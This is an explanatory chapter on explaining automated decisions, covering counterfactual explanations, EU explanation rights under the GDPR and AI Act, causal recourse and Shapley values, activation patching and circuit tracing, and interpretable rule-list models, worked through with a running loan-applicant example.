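### How the choice of distance picks the explanation

An income of 70, savings of 20 or no debt would each have changed the outcome for our applicant. The program reports whichever is nearest, so its answer depends on the distance measure d.

Simply adding up thousands treats a thousand of income like a thousand of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature varies between people:

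d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. For income, it is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. A change of 10 thousand then counts for less where incomes vary widely than where they are all similar.

Suppose the lender works in two towns. In the first, the MADs are 20 for income, 5 for savings and 4 for debt. In the second, they are 10, 10 and 4.

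| Change | Distance in thousands | Distance in the first town | Distance in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 70 | 30 | **1.5** | 3.0 |
| Savings from 5 to 20 | 15 | 3.0 | **1.5** |
| Debt from 10 to 0 | **10** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The applicant and the formula are the same in every column, but the nearest change is different each time. Someone told "clear your debt" and someone told "earn 30 thousand more" will form different ideas about why the lender refused them, though both explanations are true. The MAD also measures how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is for one of them to change. Incomes may vary a great deal in the first town, but that doesn't make it easy for this applicant to earn 75% more.

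The effect also appears in real data. Wachter and colleagues trained their 941-weight network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the program barely changed one student's exam score but raised their GPA from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the MAD version, it did not change the same student's GPA and raised their exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

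### What else a useful counterfactual needs

Researchers have added requirements beyond nearness, one of which is that the explanation should change only a few features. Squared distance does badly here because it favours many small changes over one large one. For our applicant, it changes income to 42.1, savings to 9.3 and debt to 3.6. Adding up absolute changes, as the MAD formula does, tends to leave most features unchanged.

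The altered values also have to be possible. In the law school data, race was recorded as 0 or 1, and the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original. For a second network, which predicted diabetes, they kept every value within its range in the training data. Images are harder because a search for the smallest change that makes a network relabel a photograph tends to find one that people can barely see. Researchers had already been using such searches to fool image classifiers. The altered picture seems to lie just outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the method was not yet reliable for images.

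Values that are each possible can be impossible in combination. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of advice to get a higher degree and become younger. Ruling out such combinations requires causal knowledge of how features depend on each other, which the next section covers. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left this knowledge out because they thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and explain. Varying each feature separately also makes sense for someone checking their records, since a typing error in the savings column doesn't alter the debt column.

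Advice should also be something the person can follow. Mothilal and colleagues let the user set limits, such as a maximum income, or list the features that may change. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), also returns several alternatives, because an applicant who can't raise their income may be able to save. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K).

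The first term penalises counterfactuals that fail to change the outcome. Unlike a squared penalty, it drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold. If a model approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5, the applicant would have to change far more than the lender requires to push that chance towards 1. The second term is the average distance from the actual input.

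The last term rewards variety. K is a table with an entry for each pair of counterfactuals, equal to 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D is 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart.

After DiCE finds a counterfactual, it reduces the number of changes by undoing small ones as long as the outcome holds. Suppose it finds an income of 42, savings of 20 and debt of 9, which scores 55. Returning income to its original 40 lowers the score to 53, and then returning debt to its original 10 lowers it to exactly 50. The outcome still holds, so the explanation shows the applicant only the change in savings.

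Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE, their method for generating varied counterfactuals, on four datasets covering income, bail and two kinds of loan, asking for up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly all of DiCE's were distinct and changed the outcome. On the bail data, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or failed to change the outcome. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original case, though, because a varied set has to include a wider range of changes.

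They also wanted to know whether a few examples would let someone guess how the model treats similar cases. In place of a person, they used a very simple program that gave each new case the outcome of the nearest example it had seen. With ten counterfactuals or fewer, it matched the model's outcomes about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. This is encouraging, but people may not generalise from examples in this way, and the researchers say experiments with people are still needed.

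DiCE has since become one of the most popular methods of its kind. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) recommends it for finance and healthcare, and *DiCE-Extended* (2025) modifies it to make its counterfactuals more robust.

### When good advice hides the evidence

The requirement that a person be able to make the change conflicts with one of the three original aims, helping people contest decisions. In the bail data, Mothilal and colleagues found a defendant who would have been granted bail by the model if they had been white. Defendants can't change their race, so a system built to give useful advice would hold race constant and never mention it. But the finding would be very strong evidence for a defendant who wanted to contest the decision.

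Even when the search is allowed to vary race, a counterfactual can show that a model uses race but not that it ignores it. In the law school example, the nearest counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, while those for the white students left race unchanged. A white student might have concluded from this explanation that race played no part, although the same network had scored all the students. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation, and think that statistics on large numbers of decisions are a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

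### The ten-euro phone contract

Eight years after that proposal, the EU's highest court considered what explanation people can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

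An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. A court-appointed expert thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year, so she could check the agency's account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

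Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting or obtaining their data. Article 15 lets people request information at any time, including "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person may still request human intervention, give their own view, and contest the outcome.

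In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

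The Court then remarked that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't call it one. The Court offered it as one possibility, without requiring it or promising that it would always be enough. In CK's case it probably wouldn't have been, because the agency also has to explain why the favourable score it sent her differed from the one that lost her the contract.

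Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. The Court used that recital to interpret Article 15, reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand its grounds. It therefore rejected Wachter and colleagues' reading of the law, but its ruling leaves room for the counterfactual explanations they proposed.

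### Trade secrets

The agency had argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. Under the judgment, a company that withholds information to protect a trade secret or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

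Counterfactuals should reduce the number of such disputes, since each counterfactual reveals very little about the model. Wachter and colleagues add the condition that companies can limit how many they give. In the lending example, suppose an applicant learns that 30 more of income, 15 more of savings or 10 less of debt would each have been enough. If they guess that the lender just adds up points, they can work out the whole formula from these three counterfactuals, with savings counting twice as much as income and debt three times as much. A neural network would take far more counterfactuals to work out, but the variety that makes DiCE helpful to applicants also makes it reveal more about the model.

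### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, which leaves out many loan decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk AI system's output.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with such effects, where the person sees harm to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
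| Who must explain | The company that controls the data | The organisation using the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant would normally rely on the GDPR if a machine alone refused the loan, and would rely on the AI Act if a loan officer refused it after looking at the score.

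It is not entirely clear whether that second applicant can use the right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act as a whole still became applicable on 2 August, but the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the duties attached to them, will apply to the Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), places Article 86 under "Remedies", which is not among the postponed sections.

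The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since August, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. A lender could argue that Article 86 therefore covers nothing until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

Article 86 also leaves room for argument about what an explanation must contain. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of European consumer groups, calls for guidelines based on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. BEUC wants explanations that let people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. A counterfactual alone would not meet that standard, though the standard is a campaign group's reading of Article 86.

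A counterfactual may fall short even on a narrower reading, because Article 86 concerns the whole decision and the model supplies only part of it. Suppose a loan officer refuses the applicant after seeing the score of 20. The lender can truthfully say that savings of 20 thousand would have raised the score to 50, but only the officer can say whether a score of 50 would have been enough for approval.

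## Causal models: the case for showing what causes what

A counterfactual explanation can show our applicant that an income of 70 thousand instead of 40 thousand would have secured the loan. That figure assumes nothing else on the application changes. But people who earn more usually save more, and the lender gives points for savings too, so a smaller raise might be enough. A structural causal model can describe how the applicant's savings respond to their income, which is needed to work out how much smaller the raise could be.

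### Variables and equations

A structural causal model contains an equation for each variable, which computes it from its causes and from background factors that the model doesn't explain. For the lending example, suppose the equations are

income = U₁

savings = 0.2 × income + U₂

debt = U₃

score = income + 2 × savings − 3 × debt.

U₂ covers everything apart from income that affects how much a person has saved, such as their rent. It averages zero across all applicants. For our applicant it is −3, because they have saved 5 thousand on an income of 40 thousand, and 0.2 × 40 − 3 = 5.

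The equations work in one direction, like instructions in a computer program. We could rearrange the second one algebraically to compute income from savings, but the result would be false as a causal claim, since a gift of money doesn't raise anyone's salary. Researchers often draw these models as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose the lender looks up everyone in its records with savings of 20 thousand. High earners save more, so this group's average income will be above the overall average, and that higher income raises their scores further. Now suppose an aunt gives our applicant 15 thousand, bringing their savings to 20 thousand. Their income is still 40 thousand, so they gain only the 30 points for the extra savings.

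The expected score is E[score | savings = 20] in the first case and E[score | do(savings = 20)] in the second. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means replacing the equation for savings with "savings = 20" and leaving the other equations unchanged. After that, a person's savings carry no information about their income.

When two variables share a cause, observing one can help predict the other even if intervening to change it would have no effect. For example, loan applicants with a landline may repay more reliably because older people tend to have both landlines and steadier finances. A lender could use landlines to predict repayment, but installing one wouldn't help an applicant repay.

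### Pearl's three steps

A counterfactual is about one person, so it has to take into account what we already know about them. Pearl's method does this in three steps, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, apply to decisions such as loans:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. Our applicant's savings are 3 thousand below what their income would predict, so U₂ = −3.
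2. Intervene. Replace the equation for income with income = 40 + r, where r is the raise.
3. Predict everything that follows. Savings become 0.2 × (40 + r) − 3 = 5 + 0.2r, and the score becomes (40 + r) + 2 × (5 + 0.2r) − 30 = 20 + 1.4r.

The score reaches 50 when r is 30 / 1.4, or about 21.4, so the applicant needs a raise of about 21.4 thousand. If their savings stayed the same, they would need 30 thousand.

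### The world and the network

The model above describes the applicant's finances. Researchers also build causal models of what happens inside a neural network. The variables in these models are the network's internal values, and an intervention overwrites one of them while the network runs.

A causal model of a person's finances and a causal model of a lender's network are easy to confuse because they use the same mathematics, but they have different weaknesses. The equations for the person's finances come from data or expert opinion and may be wrong. Anyone who has the network's weights knows its equations exactly, but there are far too many to understand. Even someone who fully understood the network couldn't learn from it whether a raise would increase the applicant's savings.

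### Recourse through interventions

Karimi and colleagues argue that standard counterfactual explanations tell people which values would change a decision but not which actions would produce those values. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A standard counterfactual explanation would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval.

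They therefore search for the easiest set of actions instead of the nearest successful application. For each possible action, the program uses Pearl's three steps to predict the person's new situation, then checks whether the model would approve it.

They tried this on a dataset of German loan applicants, using equations they had fitted to the data. The model classed one applicant, a 32-year-old man, as a risky customer. The advice from the usual search was to wait six years. The advice from the causal search was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By the researchers' measure, following the causal advice took 42% less effort. Across 50 applicants, the usual advice took 39% more effort on average than the causal advice for one type of model and 65% more for another.

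The causal advice's lower score on the cost measure isn't surprising, because the usual advice is one of the plans that the causal search can consider. The search therefore can't do worse if the equations are right. The measure also counts only what a person changes directly. In the salary example, it leaves out the extra $3,000 of savings, although the person has to go without something to save it. Nobody followed the advice to find out whether it worked.

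The size of the recommended raise depends on the equations being right. If our applicant actually saved only a tenth of any extra income, a raise of 21.4 thousand would add 25.7 points. They would reapply with a score of 45.7, and the lender would refuse them again. The advice to earn 30 thousand more is safer in this example, because it works as long as a raise doesn't reduce savings or increase debt.

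A causal model can also distinguish features that people can change directly from those that change only when other features do. For example, an applicant can't set their own credit score, but it may improve if they earn or save more. Karimi and colleagues would let the search account for that improvement without advising the applicant to "raise your credit score".

### The better-paid job

In the examples so far, the causal links helped the applicant, but they can also make the advice fail. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but adds 3 points for each year in the current job, and requires a score of 70. Someone with our applicant's finances and ten years in their job scores 20 + 30 = 50. A counterfactual explanation would be that an income of 60 thousand, 20 thousand more than they have, would have been enough.

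So they find a new job that pays 60 thousand. Their savings rise from 5 to 9, and the higher income and savings add 28 points to their score. But the new job also resets their years of service to zero, which takes away 30 points, so their score falls to 48. Following the explanation has left them further from getting the loan.

A raise of 14.3 thousand from their current employer would have been enough, but a new job would have to pay 35.7 thousand more. The effect of higher income on the score depends on which action produces it. Karimi and colleagues mention this case, in which a higher-paying job changes both income and length of employment, but leave such actions to later work.

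They give a similar example from farming. A model that predicts rice yields might suggest moving a paddy uphill. But the temperature could drop by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield might not improve.

### Sharing credit between causes

If low income is part of the reason for our applicant's low savings, perhaps income should get some of the blame that feature attribution assigns to savings. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a way to do this. They keep Shapley's rule of adding features one at a time and averaging over all orders, but change the value of a group of known features S to

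v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Here f(X) is the model's output. The formula gives the average output if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values and the other features changed accordingly.

The average applicant has an income of 50, savings of 10 and a score of 55. Setting income to 40 lowers the score by 10 directly, and by another 4 because expected savings fall from 10 to 8. Setting savings to this applicant's actual value of 5 then lowers the score by 6 more. In the opposite order, setting savings to 5 lowers the score by 10 without changing income, and setting income to 40 then lowers it by another 10. Averaging the two orders gives −12 for income and −8 for savings.

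| | Ordinary Shapley | Causal Shapley | Causal, income always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −12 | −14 |
| Savings | −10 | −8 | −6 |
| Debt | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| **Total** | **−35** | **−35** | **−35** |

The last column uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues think this version may suit events with a clear order in time, but warn that adding a causal link with no strength can change it abruptly.

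A model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. illustrates how causal Shapley values differ from ordinary ones. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Ordinary Shapley values give almost the same explanation for both days, attributing the predictions mostly to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values attribute some of the prediction to the season, so they explain the two days differently. The method doesn't require a full set of equations here, only the knowledge that the season affects the weather and not the other way round.

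Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain things, because people compare what happened with what is normal in the circumstances. They hope such explanations will help build trust, but say user studies still need to confirm that the explanations meet people's needs.

### What to do with absent features

SHAP treats some features as unknown but leaves open what values the model should receive in their place. The causal version is one of three ways to choose those values.

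- The marginal answer is to draw the missing values from the whole dataset.
- The conditional answer is to draw them from cases that match the known features. If we know that income is 40, we draw savings from people who earn 40.
- The causal answer is to draw them from what would happen if somebody set the known features to those values.

Lundberg and Lee used the conditional version in their theory and the marginal one, as an approximation, in their software. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the correct one. In a simple example, a model outputs its first input and ignores its second. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match in the data. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version attributes 0.25 to each input, because knowing either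 one reveals the other. The marginal version attributes 0.5 to the first input and nothing to the second, because the model never uses the second.

Janzing and colleagues also use Pearl's do-operator, but they apply it to the program, where a programmer can change one input without changing the others, regardless of what causes what in the world. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the world, where changing one thing may change others. Both groups can therefore claim to give "the causal" attribution and still report different numbers.

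Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on real loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each method, and set the top-ranked features to their average values. This reduced the predicted risk much more when they used the marginal ranking. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes determining the response. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes because it spread credit among genes that vary together.

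The loan test slightly favoured the marginal version, though. It changed one feature at a time while holding the others fixed, which is the kind of change marginal values measure. A real applicant whose savings depend on their income usually can't change their income and keep their savings the same.

Chen and colleagues also found that the conditional version gave credit to body mass index in a model that predicted deaths without using it. They suggest this apparent error could help detect bias, for example if a lender removes race from its model and other features stand in for it.

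Both versions have problems. The marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a tiny income with huge savings. The conditional version needs another model of how the features are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both problems as serious. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two versions as answers to different questions and describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based method.

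Causal Shapley values can mislead as well. Suppose a blood reading rises with a disease and also after a meal. A good model will subtract the effect of a recent meal, so the meal gets a negative attribution, and a reader might conclude that eating protects against the disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) demonstrates this kind of error with simulated data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a related method that divides up the real outcome instead of the model's prediction. It would give the meal no credit, since meals don't cause the disease, but it would also give none to the blood reading, even though the model relies on it.

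### What a network uses

Researchers who study the inside of a network can make interventions that would be impossible on an economy or a brain. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are the activations, the values that the network's inner layers compute. Anyone with the weights can set an activation to any value and see what happens. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. The difficulty is finding a description that people can understand.

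An older approach is to train a second, simpler model, called a probe, to read information from the activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. But a network may contain information it never uses. A probe might recover an applicant's age from a lender's network just because age is correlated with income. If overwriting the activations that encode age leaves every score the same, the network wasn't using them.

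The central claim of advocates of causal methods is that only an intervention can separate what a model uses from what merely accompanies its output. This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, but a weaker one against feature attribution, because LIME also intervenes when it deletes words or greys out parts of a picture. LIME changes only the inputs, however, while causal methods can also test the steps between input and output.

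### Mediation and patching

Mediation analysis can test those steps by dividing an effect according to the route it takes. In the lending example, each extra thousand of income adds 1.4 points, 1 directly and 0.4 through savings, so savings are a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies it to gender bias in language models, with individual neurons and other components as the mediators. Suppose a model tends to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she". A researcher could run the sentence again with one neuron set to the value it takes for a sentence about a man. If "he" becomes more likely, some of the effect passes through that neuron.

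Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for people who aren't experts, explains it with three runs of a language model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
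2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Researchers repeat the test at many layers and words to find where the information is.

They often measure the shift with the formula

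recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the measure is how far "Paris" leads "Rome" in the model's internal scores. It leads by 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run), trails by 4 on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run) and leads by 1 after the patch. The recovery is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference.

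Patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places together, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for simplified cases.

### A circuit small enough to check

Patching shows that a component matters, but researchers also want to know what it does. Causal abstraction lets them propose a simple causal model of the whole computation and test whether the network responds to interventions in the same way as the model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with only two neurons.

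The network should answer "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. We might imagine that the first input records whether an applicant has a job, and the second whether they have a clean payment record. The two neurons compute

A = 0.45 × job + 0.05 × record

B = 0.05 × job + 0.50 × record,

and the network answers "yes" if A + B is greater than 1.

| Job | Record | A | B | A + B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
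| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

All four answers are right. A natural explanation is that A represents the job, B represents the record, and the network checks that both are present. To test this, we run the network on one applicant, the base, and replace one neuron's value with its value for another applicant, the source.

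If the base has a clean record but no job, and the source has a job but no clean record, copying A from the source gives A = 0.45 and B = 0.50. These sum to 0.95, so the network outputs "no". If the explanation were right, the network would combine "job" from the source with "clean record" from the base and output "yes".

There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. For neuron A, the explanation predicts "yes" in four of them, where the source has a job and the base has a clean record. The sums in those four cases are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95, so the network outputs "yes" only once. The other twelve predictions, all "no", are correct. Neuron B also has three failures, which makes 6 in 32 swaps.

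Geiger and colleagues call the success rate the interchange intervention accuracy. For one neuron it is

accuracy = (1/N²) × Σ 1[ simple model's answer = network's answer ],

where N is the number of possible inputs, the sum runs over every pair of base and source, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Here the average for the two neurons is 26/32, or 81.25%. The explanation predicts every ordinary answer correctly but is only partly true of the inside of the network, because each neuron also carries a little information about the other input.

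They then adjusted the weights to correct one of the failed swaps, which raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers. Developers can therefore use the method to train a network to follow an understandable procedure, as well as to check whether it already does.

The accuracy is the kind of graded measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it that way. In large networks a concept is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first have to find the combination that represents it. They rarely get perfect accuracy in such networks, and even when the score is high, a different explanation might score equally well.

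Some swaps also put the network into a state that no real input could produce, such as the total of 0.95 above. A critic could reasonably argue that a failure in that state shouldn't count against an explanation, much as critics of marginal Shapley values object to the use of impossible applicants.

A large network has too many possible pairs to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. Asiaee objects that they usually report a single figure without saying how uncertain it is. Under the simplest formula in Asiaee's paper, researchers need about 4,600 random swaps to estimate the accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and they have to fix that number in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.

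### From Dallas to Austin

With causal abstraction, researchers have to propose an explanation before they can test it. Attribution graphs help them find one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed this method at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for part of the model, made of units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The effect of one unit on another is then the first unit's activity multiplied by a weight, and the arrows of the graph represent these effects. Finally, a program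 removes the less important units and arrows, and the researchers label and group what remains.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out in two steps. In the graph, units for Dallas led to units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

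A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California units from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to name California's capital.

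The researchers found something similar in poetry. The model had to write a second line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and units for the words "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the line. Changing those units changed how the line ended. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

The published examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they report, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Without the correction terms, the best replacement for a smaller test model matched the original's next-word prediction only half the time. The method also can't explain why the model moves information from one word to another, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

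Even after the program has removed most of the detail, a graph often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of arrows, and experts need some time to learn to read one. A regulator could employ such experts, but a loan applicant would have to trust their interpretation.

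## The case for earning trust without after-the-fact explanations

Some critics object to all three families of methods because a loan applicant usually can't check an explanation any better than they can check the model. Some of these critics would instead base trust on models that people can read directly, and others on thorough testing or on institutions that can audit a system and correct its mistakes.

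### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be a copy of it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simpler model used to explain a lender's model agrees with it on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

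A model built to approximate another may use different features, even if their predictions almost always match. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of it that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. The COMPAS formula is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it uses race.

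This argument is strongest against stand-in models such as LIME's. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because a counterfactual is a true statement about the model, though only about a very small part of it. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that counterfactuals don't help a decision-maker combine the model's output with facts outside the database.

Rudin would replace COMPAS with something like this rule list, which a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The user applies the first rule that fits.

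| Rule | Prediction for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–20 and male | Arrest |
| Aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

On the Broward County data, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

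CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible rule lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts eliminate most of them, and the program found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

Rudin also gives a points table for predicting arrest within three years of release. A person gets up to three points for earlier arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, and loses one for being 40 or over. The predicted risk is 11.9% at −1 points, 50% at 1 point and 95.3% at 4 points. A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests therefore has a predicted risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old with the same record has a predicted risk of 11.9%.

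Anyone can check these models and object to them. The rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested, but that a woman of the same age and record will not. A judge might reasonably refuse to use it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept that readable models can produce distrust. They write that such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself".

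Atf and Lewis discuss a similar distinction, which they credit to Dwyer. "Trust enforcement" means presenting selected information to make people trust something, while "trust empowerment" means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. After-the-fact explanations can serve either purpose. A lender that has several true counterfactuals and shows only the one that makes its model look most sensible is practising trust enforcement.

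### What readable models cost

Rudin rejects the common belief among researchers that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in which each feature means something by itself, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that for many problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, which makes it more likely that at least one is readable.

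They concede that making a model extremely small almost always makes it somewhat less accurate. Babic and colleagues, who think the enthusiasm for explanations in healthcare is overstated, would sometimes accept that loss as "the price we pay for procedural fairness", Pearson reports on the news site HealthExec.

Language and images are harder cases for readable models. A rule about a single pixel would mean little to anyone, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledged in a 2021 survey that neural networks had the advantage on such data. They recommend partly readable networks, such as ones that classify a picture by comparing it with earlier cases, and report that these had matched black boxes on difficult image benchmarks. But people can follow only some of the steps in such a network. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and a points table could not do what a chatbot does. The argument for readable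 models is therefore much stronger for credit and bail, where the input is a short table of facts about a person.

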